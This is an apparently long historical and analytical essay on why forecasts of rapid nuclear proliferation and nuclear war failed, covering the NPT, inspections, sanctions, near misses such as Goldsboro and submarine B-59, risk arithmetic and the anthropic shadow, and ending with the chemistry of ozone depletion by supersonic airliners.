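In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how hard it was to build a nuclear weapon. It hired two physicists with recent doctorates and no knowledge of weapons, and asked them to design a bomb using only public literature. A third physicist replaced one of them partway through. They chose the harder of the two basic designs, implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to start a runaway chain reaction. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment in writing and laboratory staff sent back the likely result. After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

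The physicists did not have to obtain any plutonium, though, and specialists generally consider acquiring fissile material the hardest step in building a bomb (Hymans, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*). Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%. To reach that level, a country must spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges for months, or use another large process that is hard to keep running. The alternative is plutonium, which must be made in a reactor and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel in a chemical plant.

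Many experts expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making nuclear bombs. Hymans tested that expectation against a standard list of countries that had committed themselves to getting a weapon, excluding those that only explored the idea. There were 17 such projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after an average of about seven years. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, after an average of about 17 years, and six failed. Hymans counted the outcome of the remaining project, Iran's, as undecided.

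If success were unrelated to the starting date, a split this lopsided would arise only about one time in a hundred. The average times are less reliable, because the later figure comes from just three projects: South Africa's took five years, Pakistan's 18 and North Korea's 29. South Africa was faster than Britain or France. Hymans also warns that every such list is unreliable, since governments hide their programmes and scholars disagree about what counts as one. Sweden did serious bomb research before 1970 and then stopped, but it is classed as an explorer, so the early record still shows no failures.

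Hymans attributes the decline to bad management. A bomb project needs thousands of scientists and technicians to do meticulous work for years, and political leaders in states with weak institutions tend to wreck it by interfering. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013) summarises the case studies. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's relative Hussein Kamel took over the programme in 1987, switched enrichment methods and set deadlines that frightened the scientists. By the 1991 war, after ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq's centrifuges had accumulated no enriched uranium. Juan Perón, Argentina's president after the Second World War, alienated the country's physicists and trusted an Austrian fraudster. In China, by contrast, Mao Zedong gave the project high priority and let a gifted organiser, Nie Rongzhen, run it.

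Bad management probably ruined several of these projects, but two other factors could also explain the overall trend. The countries that tried after 1970 were mostly poorer and less industrial than the pioneers, because the rich countries that could have built a bomb quickly were no longer trying. The later projects also usually had to work in secret and buy parts from smugglers, because by then a treaty and export controls restricted them. Kamel's reliance on the black market was partly a management failure and partly a consequence of regulation.

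### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but promise to negotiate disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

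Each treaty member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors measure the material, install seals and cameras, and return to check that nothing is missing. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for a bomb.

Inspectors who check only declared material can miss a secret programme. After the 1991 war, they learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. CSIS reports that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later thought it might have been less than a year from a test. The uranium was fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for research reactors, and which Iraq had begun a crash effort to divert, so it need not contradict Hymans's account of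 empty centrifuges. In response, the IAEA undertook to look for undeclared activity as well as check declarations. The Additional Protocol, an agreement it approved in 1997, gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors still largely missed a reactor that Syria was building at Al-Kibar.

Export controls are the other half of the system. India made its 1974 device using a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both obtained for peaceful purposes. At about the same time, a scientist working for Pakistan stole enrichment know-how from a project in the Netherlands. In an essay in Squassoni's collection, Hibbs describes how these shocks led supplier countries to identify and restrict dangerous exports.

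The IAEA can only report what it finds, and governments decide whether to impose sanctions or use force. CSIS points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, and that North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

### Did the treaty make a difference?

The NPT could have nearly universal membership and still have no effect, if the countries that signed it were the ones that never wanted a bomb. Potter reports several findings consistent with this. The political scientists Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar found that countries with few enemies, or with little ability to build a bomb, joined early, while those with more to lose held back. Etel Solingen examined nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and concluded that most of those that gave up the bomb had decided to do so before ratifying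 the treaty. Hymans argues that if the treaty had been so important, many more countries would have built bombs before it existed.

Statistical studies disagree about whether the treaty reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces a tally by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in which six of 13 studies associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Philipp Bleek found that signing had no effect on whether a country started a weapons programme, but that members that did start one were less likely to finish. That is what one would expect if inspections and export controls obstruct a determined government without changing its wishes, and it offers another explanation for the failed projects Hymans describes.

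Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the sorting problem. They treated each country in each year, such as Brazil in 1980, as a separate case. They first estimated how likely the country was to ratify the treaty that year, using characteristics that might also affect its interest in nuclear weapons. They then paired cases in which the country was a member with similar cases in which it was not, imitating the comparison group in a medical trial. In the matched sample, the estimated probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

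Matching can only balance what researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to act like one that doesn't, so two matched countries may still differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible so far but suspects that no statistical method will settle the question, because governments chose whether to join.

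Both camps may be partly right, since the treaty could have been irrelevant to Japan and a serious obstacle to Libya. Inspections also reassure a country that its neighbours aren't building bombs, which weakens its own reason for wanting one. That benefit extends to countries that signed willingly, and comparisons of members with non-members will tend to miss it.

### Guarantees, sanctions and force

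A country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less need of its own bomb. American analysts used this reasoning in 1960 to predict that European countries would refrain from building nuclear weapons for as long as US promises remained credible. Potter reports Solingen's doubts about it. Japanese interest in nuclear weapons did not rise and fall with the perceived reliability of the American guarantee. Superpower commitments to Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea did not stop those countries from pursuing the bomb, and South Africa and Brazil gave up their efforts without any guarantee. Potter finds this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Guarantees also vary in strength, and a treaty backed by American troops offers more than an arms-supply relationship like Iraq's with Moscow.

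*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting weapons programmes, so it is misleading to judge them by Pakistan and North Korea, which built bombs despite them. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. Governments that depended on the United States could then expect sanctions if they pursued a weapons programme, and most never started one. The countries that went ahead had little to lose from sanctions, which failed to stop them. Hymans's list mostly supports Miller's argument. Five projects on it began after 1977, in Brazil, North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and only Brazil had close economic ties to the United States at the time.

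The United States did not always apply the pressure. US intelligence analysts warned in 1966 that the superpowers might not put non-proliferation ahead of their other aims. In the 1980s the United States waived sanctions on Pakistan because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan finished its bomb.

The two superpowers also worked together, which few people would have predicted in 1960. CSIS, citing the historian Francis Gavin's *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012), traces the NPT to their shared alarm at China's nuclear test in 1964. Each also restrained its own allies. McNamara's table gives no dates for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, and notes only that the Soviet Union prohibited them from developing nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union refused when American officials suggested a joint attack on China's nuclear sites. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers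 concluded in September 1964 that they would rather see a Chinese test than attack without provocation, and China tested a month later.

Israel has been more willing to bomb, destroying Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's Al-Kibar reactor in 2007. Syria does not seem to have rebuilt. The strike on Osirak, however, may have pushed Iraq toward a bomb, because the list that Hymans uses dates Saddam Hussein's dedicated weapons project to 1982, the year after. The war over Kuwait, which the United States and its allies fought for other reasons, ended that project. If the estimate that Iraq was less than a year from a test is right, luck played a part, because Iraq might have had a bomb first if it had postponed the invasion. Judging by Hymans's account of the disorder under Kamel, though, the project would probably have taken longer than estimated.

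### Sweden and South Korea

Sweden was near the top of nearly every early list of countries likely to build nuclear weapons, and with good reason. Its defence research institute began studying the bomb in 1945, its supreme commander publicly asked for one in 1954, and its engineers planned heavy-water reactors that could have made plutonium. It had its own uranium and belonged to no alliance. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, and the party's women's organisation was strongly opposed. From the late 1950s the government restricted the work to research on protection against nuclear attack, which kept the option of building a bomb open. The armed forces lost enthusiasm when they realised that the money would have to come out of their budget for aircraft and other conventional weapons, and by the mid-1960s they had dropped the idea. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

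Sweden would almost certainly have no bomb even without the treaty, because it decided against building one before the treaty existed. Technical difficulty slowed the work but did not stop it. Cost mattered more. Sweden could afford a bomb, but its generals preferred to spend the money on fighter aircraft. The United States also had some influence, because it supplied civilian nuclear technology on condition that Sweden use it peacefully, and because many Swedish officers assumed the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked. But the forecast failed mainly because it wrongly assumed that a country able to build a bomb would want one.

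President Park Chung-hee of South Korea, facing a hostile North, started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw 20,000 of its troops. His government negotiated to buy a plant from France for extracting plutonium from reactor fuel. American officials discovered the programme after India's 1974 nuclear test. They threatened to block loans for a civilian power reactor and warned that the alliance was at stake. Canada, which was selling South Korea another reactor, also applied pressure. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976. Some weapons research continued for a while, and the list that Hymans uses records the project as ending after eight years.

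South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, while it was still trying to buy the French plutonium plant, so its ratification did not show that it had given up. It gave up under American pressure, which worked because South Korea depended on the United States for both defence and credit. Without that pressure, it would probably have had the plant, and possibly a bomb in the 1980s. Taiwan similarly continued secret work after joining the treaty early. It stopped for good only in 1988, when the United States, tipped off by a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist, made it shut down the reactor.

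### Iran and the treaty in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, a figure that *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates to 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. That uranium would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran knows where it is.

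Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The bombing greatly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but it also left other countries without the inspections that would have shown what Iran did next.

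A second and longer war began with American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026. In June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending it, but the 60 days they had set for a final agreement ran out in August. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in an interview reported in Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT. He said it still observed the late supreme leader's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future". In November members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty and changing the country's nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

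The 2026 NPT review conference failed over the same dispute. Treaty members hold these conferences every five years or so, and diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks in April and May. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, gave up without putting the draft forward, and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

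That may be too gloomy, because the treaty remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a document. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and thinks such meetings should not focus on regional issues. But Khotcholava (2026) finds in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that the members are still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. An Iranian withdrawal would do more damage than any failed conference. It would be only the second withdrawal in the treaty's history, and it would come after two nuclear-armed states bombed Iran while it was a member.

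The next countries to seek nuclear weapons may include American allies, for the first time since the 1970s. A Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll published in 2022 found that 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build them if the threat from the North grew. Three months later, he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT in exchange for a larger say in American nuclear planning, which suggests that American guarantees still have some effect. In March 2025, as Europeans doubted that the United States would defend them, Prime Minister Donald Tusk told the Polish parliament that Poland should reach for the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones. None of this amounts to a weapons programme, and the record of past forecasts is a reason to be cautious about predicting one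 from talk alone. But these countries have the industry and money that Libya and Iraq lacked, so technical difficulty would not delay them for long if they chose to build a bomb.

### Why the bomb spread slowly

The reasons there are nine nuclear states and not 25 differ from country to country. Canada, Sweden and most of the other rich countries on the early lists could have built a bomb but decided they didn't want one, so the forecast was wrong about them largely because it assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want to. American protection probably made that decision easier for some, especially West Germany. South Korea and Taiwan wanted a bomb and had the skill to make one. The evidence for deliberate prevention is strongest in these two cases, because the programmes stopped after the countries came under pressure. Libya, Iraq and Syria wanted a bomb but lacked the skill to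 make one, which slowed them down. Treaty rules and export controls made the work harder still, and the delays gave other governments time to find out and intervene.

The NPT's separate contribution is the hardest to measure. Sweden would have forgone nuclear weapons even without the treaty, and South Korea cheated despite signing it. But inspectors and export controls provided much of the information and legal grounds used by countries pressing others not to build the bomb. The treaty probably made the bomb a good deal slower and riskier to get, though it did little to change what determined governments wanted.

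Six countries have built nuclear weapons since Kennedy spoke in 1963, and the intervals between them have tended to lengthen: China in 1964, Israel by about 1967, India in 1974, South Africa by 1979, Pakistan by about 1990 and North Korea in 2006. No country has followed in the twenty years since. The forecasters of 1963 correctly predicted that the number would grow, though they were wrong about the pace and many of the countries. Each new arsenal also added to the separate danger that someone would use a nuclear weapon.

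## Nuclear war since 1945

In December 1960 the English novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that it was a "certainty" that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at the most. As Mueller notes in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Snow's prediction assumed that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union would continue and accelerate. The race did continue, and each side built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. But no nuclear bomb has exploded since Snow's prediction, except in tests.

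Mueller also quotes the strategist Herman Kahn, who thought a cataclysm might come before 1965 unless people thought more seriously about strategy. A CIA director expected a Chinese bomb to make nuclear war "almost inevitable". In the 1970s, one scientist who had worked on nuclear technology expected an explosion to kill a lot of people every four or five years.

### Deterrence, taboo, engineering and luck

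The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence. A government has a strong reason not to attack if it expects its enemy's nuclear weapons to survive a first strike and be used in retaliation. Mueller thinks the leading countries would have avoided a third world war even if nobody had invented the bomb, and that forecasters like Snow wrongly assumed that weapons and arms races cause wars. He points out that after the Cold War, Russia and the United States kept enough weapons to destroy each other, yet people almost stopped worrying that they would. But that is evidence about fear, which can fall faster than the danger does. Mueller's claim can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons.

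Another explanation is a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Thomas Schelling described a convention that they are different from other weapons, so a government that used them would badly damage its reputation. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using them, which is consistent with such a taboo. However, nuclear weapons might not have won either war, and Mueller doubts that the taboo has had much practical effect.

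Deterrence and taboos can restrain people who are deciding whether to start a nuclear war, but they can't stop a bomb from falling out of a damaged aircraft. Deterrence makes such accidents more likely because it requires weapons that are ready to use. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with observing that a nuclear state wants a bomb that always goes off when ordered and never at any other time, and that these two requirements can conflict. Engineers therefore added switches and locks. In 1963 Washington and Moscow opened a hot line so that their leaders could talk before a mistake led to war.

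If all these precautions were reliable, luck would have played little part in preventing nuclear war. We can check whether they were by examining what kept past incidents from escalating.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, four weeks after Snow's speech, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The United States kept armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

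A 1987 safety review, which Wellerstein quotes, describes what happened to one of the bombs. The crew could pull out its arming pin from the cockpit with a cord. As the aircraft twisted apart, the weapons bay bent enough to pull the pin out, which armed a generator inside the bomb. When the bomb fell from the bay, a cable came loose and the generator switched on the power. Pressure switches then responded to the descent, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries started. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. There was no nuclear explosion because the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe". The bomb's yield was nearly 4 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

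Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in a 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) summarises his finding that, of four safety mechanisms, one did not work in the air and the aircraft's break-up defeated two others.

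In an internal Sandia film, engineers acknowledge that one could say the bomb worked exactly as designed. But they also mention about 30 incidents in which ready-safe switches had operated by accident. Thirty faults across a large stockpile over several years would make a fault in any one bomb on a given night unlikely. But wiring is more likely to be damaged when an aircraft breaks up than in a storage bunker, and Jones worried about a short circuit. Robert McNamara told officials at a 1963 meeting that the United States had avoided nuclear explosions in North Carolina and in another crash in Texas "by the slightest margin of chance".

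An explosion at Goldsboro would probably not have started a war. As Wellerstein points out, a single bomb on North Carolina would have been an odd way for the Soviet Union to begin one. But the explosion would have killed a great many people and fulfilled Snow's prediction within a month of his making it.

### The submarine B-59, 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Their crews endured extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). American ships and aircraft pursued one of the submarines, B-59, until its batteries ran down, and it had to surface on the night of 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis (National Security Archive, 2022).

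When the captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, American aircraft were flying 20 to 30 metres overhead, shining searchlights and firing cannon past the submarine. He thought war had started, so he called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and some equipment blocked the narrow stairway, and Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

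This version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines and did not see the incident. In his only known public account, given in 1997, Arkhipov mentioned the lights and gunfire but treated a nuclear launch as something that might have happened, and he left out his own part. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes a different account by Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting "We're going to blast them now!" while the submarine was still underwater, then regaining control of himself, consulting Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and deciding to surface.

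The accounts disagree about when and where this happened, but in both the captain wanted to use the torpedo and changed his mind in the company of calmer officers. In neither account did a lock or a hot line stop him. Of the cases described here, this one looks most like luck, because the brigade had four submarines and its only chief of staff happened to be aboard this one. Sinking American warships with a nuclear weapon might not have led to all-out war, but President Kennedy would have come under great pressure to respond with nuclear weapons.

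### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker near Moscow reported that Soviet satellites had detected the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Earlier that month, a Soviet pilot had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm.

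In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons: nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had picked up nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov, who is often credited with saving the world, could not have launched a strike himself. If he had reported an attack, the warning would have gone to the military leadership and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who would still have had to order a response. Within minutes, ground radars would also have shown that no missiles were coming. More safeguards remained than at Goldsboro, but leaders who believed they were under attack might not have waited for the radars.

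### Do the safeguards work?

The political scientist Scott Sagan used American incidents of this kind in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to compare two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technology. One is that they can avoid almost all serious accidents if their leaders put safety first, install backups and learn from mistakes. The other, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and too fast for operators to step in. Sagan found more support for the second theory in the archives, although the clean record of American nuclear forces had seemed to favour the first.

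During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw what was probably a bear climbing the fence, took it for an intruder, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan also found that backups can create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed in Greenland in January 1968 had been monitoring the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had exploded near the radar, the explosion would have looked very much like the start of an attack.

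Organisations are also slow to learn from accidents, partly because they conceal them. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to keep the B-59 incident secret for almost 40 years. After Goldsboro, the United States kept flying armed bombers around the clock. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), another B-52 carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966, and the Pentagon ended the flights only after the Greenland crash two years later.

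The reply to Sagan is that at least one safeguard worked in every accident. Designers install several because they expect some to fail, so a bomb that doesn't explode after three of its four safeguards fail has arguably worked as designed. Engineers also learned from the accidents, though slowly, and Wellerstein considers today's American weapons much safer than the ones at Goldsboro.

Multiple safeguards are more reassuring if they fail independently, as with the arguments for collider safety. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will all fail together once in 100 million times. But at Goldsboro one safeguard was useless in the air and a single event defeated two more, so at that rate the chance of the last one failing too would have been one in 100. Sagan's argument is strongest on this point, because accidents that test one safeguard tend to damage the others.

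### The arithmetic of a clean record

How much can we learn from the simple fact that there has been no nuclear war since 1945? Suppose that every year carries the same chance *p* of a nuclear war, whatever happened in other years. The chance of avoiding war in one year is 1 − *p*, so the chance of avoiding it for 81 years in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁸¹

The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the highest value that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we look for the *p* that would produce 81 clean years only 5% of the time:

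(1 − *p*)⁸¹ = 0.05

The 81st root of 0.05 is about 0.964, so *p* is about 0.036, or 3.6% a year. This is an upper limit, so the true chance could be far lower.

For a single best guess, we can use a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed that before we have any evidence, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If an event has then happened *s* times in *n* years, its chance in the next year is

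(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (81 + 2) ≈ 1.2%

This answer depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which implies that in 1945 the chance of nuclear war in the following year was 50%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, halves the answer to 0.6%.

We can also check how well the record lets us distinguish between levels of danger. If by "certainty" Snow meant a 95% chance within ten years, the annual chance would have been about 26%.

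| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (Snow) | less than 1 in a billion | almost 100% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |

The record refutes Snow, but it hardly distinguishes between the last two rows. A world with a 1% annual chance of nuclear war would get through 81 years without one almost half the time, and its people might well conclude that deterrence was reliable. The actual chance has also changed from year to year, and was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995. The calculation limits only the average over the whole period, so it is little help in estimating the risk for next year.

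The annual chance of nuclear war is roughly the number of dangerous incidents per year multiplied by the chance that one of them leads to war. The absence of war limits only how large that product is likely to be, so near misses can add information about the two numbers separately. Counting incidents doesn't help much by itself, because a long list of false alarms that all ended harmlessly shows both that alarms were common and that people usually caught them.

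The details of the incidents are more useful. Suppose a historian judges that ten of them each had a one-in-ten chance of causing a war. We would then expect one war in 81 years, an annual chance of 1.2%, even though none occurred. If each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the annual figure would be about 0.01%. Much of the disagreement between Sagan and more optimistic readers is about how likely each incident was to cause a war. Nobody can measure that likelihood, but a blocked stairway helped to stop a nuclear torpedo, which is a reason to estimate it higher than if a lock had done so.

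### The anthropic shadow

The observation selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom raised about particle colliders also applies to war. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this effect leads people who estimate risks from the past to underestimate the worst ones.

Their simplest model has two numbers: *P*, the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and *Q*, the chance that humanity survives it. By Bayes's formula, the chance that there is a catastrophe in our past, given that we exist, is

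*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Suppose that on each of 100 planets like ours, the chance of a catastrophe (*P*) is 0.5 and the chance that people survive it (*Q*) is 0.1. Fifty planets have the catastrophe, and people survive on five of them. People also live on the 50 planets that avoided it, so 55 planets still have people, and only five of those, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their history. The true chance was 50%, about 5.5 times as high. As *Q* falls towards zero, the error grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that nobody could survive. They apply the idea mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, for which scientists rely on geological records.

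In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that we could never find such a catastrophe in our past, but denies that this biases our estimates as survivorship bias does. An example from the philosopher John Leslie helps show why one might agree. A prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has excellent reason to think that they meant to miss.

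The same reasoning applies to the planets. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, every surviving planet would have a clean record, so the record adds no evidence beyond the fact of survival. But survival is evidence that the danger is low, because far fewer planets survive when it is high. If the chance of a fatal catastrophe is either 1% or 90%, survival is 99% likely in the first case and 10% likely in the second, which favours the first by about ten to one. A clean record would favour it by the same ratio for an outside observer who was in no danger. The shadow appears only if we take our existence for granted before looking at the record and never count it as evidence. Thomas's side seems to have the better argument, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

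For nuclear war the dispute matters little, because most of the wars that people feared would have left survivors. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the true chance can exceed the estimate by a factor of at most 1 ÷ *Q*. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war (*Q* = 0.9), correcting for the shadow would raise Laplace's 1.2% to no more than about 1.3%. One could instead count people, because a war that killed half of them would leave half as many to look back on it. For such a war, the correction would at most double the estimate to about 2.4%, still below the 3.6% limit. There is practically no shadow for an accident like the one at Goldsboro, since nearly everyone in the world would have survived it.

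## Supersonic airliners, CFCs and the ozone layer

The threat to the ozone layer is easier to study than the risk of nuclear war in 1962, because scientists have measured the layer's thickness from the ground since the 1920s. In the 1970s chemists warned that supersonic transports (SSTs) and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might destroy much of it. SSTs were airliners meant to fly faster than sound in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that starts 10 to 15 kilometres up. CFCs were chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The two warnings rested on almost the same chemistry, but hardly any airline wanted SSTs, while CFCs sold so well that it took a treaty to get rid of them.

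### How catalysts destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). In the stratosphere, it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. There is so little of it that all the ozone above a typical town, brought to ground-level pressure, would form a layer about 3 millimetres thick. Scientists call this 300 Dobson units.

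Sunlight makes ozone by splitting oxygen molecules, whose atoms then join other molecules:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Ozone disappears again when it meets a free oxygen atom and the two turn back into ordinary oxygen. That reaction is slow, but nitric oxide (NO) speeds it up in two steps:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The second step regenerates the nitric oxide used in the first, so the net reaction is O₃ + O → 2 O₂. Nitric oxide is therefore a catalyst, and each molecule can repeat the cycle many times. This is how a few parts per billion of nitrogen oxides can control the amount of ozone, which is about a thousand times more abundant.

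Chlorine (Cl) works in the same way:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

One chlorine atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

The two cycles also interfere with each other. Chlorine monoxide (ClO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) can combine into chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone. The damage from one pollutant therefore depends on how much of the other is present, which made forecasting difficult.

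### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy announced an American SST programme in June 1963, and Boeing later won the design contract. The aircraft would carry more than 200 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, about 20 kilometres up. The government agreed to pay most of the cost of the prototypes and hoped to recover the money from royalties on sales, which officials forecast at about 500 aircraft.

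Most early opponents objected to the noise. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by making more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The engines would also have been extremely loud at take-off. Economists who rarely agreed, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed subsidizing the aircraft.

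Concern about ozone came late and focused at first on the water vapour from jet engines, which breaks up in the stratosphere into fragments that destroy ozone. Scientists expected a large fleet of supersonic airliners to raise the amount of water there by about 10%. On 2 March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House subcommittee that the resulting loss of ozone would cause thousands of extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Congressmen used his research on reports of unidentified flying objects to ridicule his testimony.

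Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought people were worrying about the wrong exhaust gas. Jet engines are hot enough to combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air into nitric oxide. An influential study in 1970 had advised that nitrogen oxides could be neglected. But Johnston had worked on the reaction between ozone and nitrogen dioxide since the 1940s, and he heard the ozone problem discussed at a government workshop in mid-March 1971. Soon afterwards he wrote *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, which estimated that 500 SSTs emitting the expected amount of nitrogen oxides at 20 kilometres for two years would roughly double the nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. According to the version *Science* published on 6 August 1971, the fleet could cut the ozone layer by about half.

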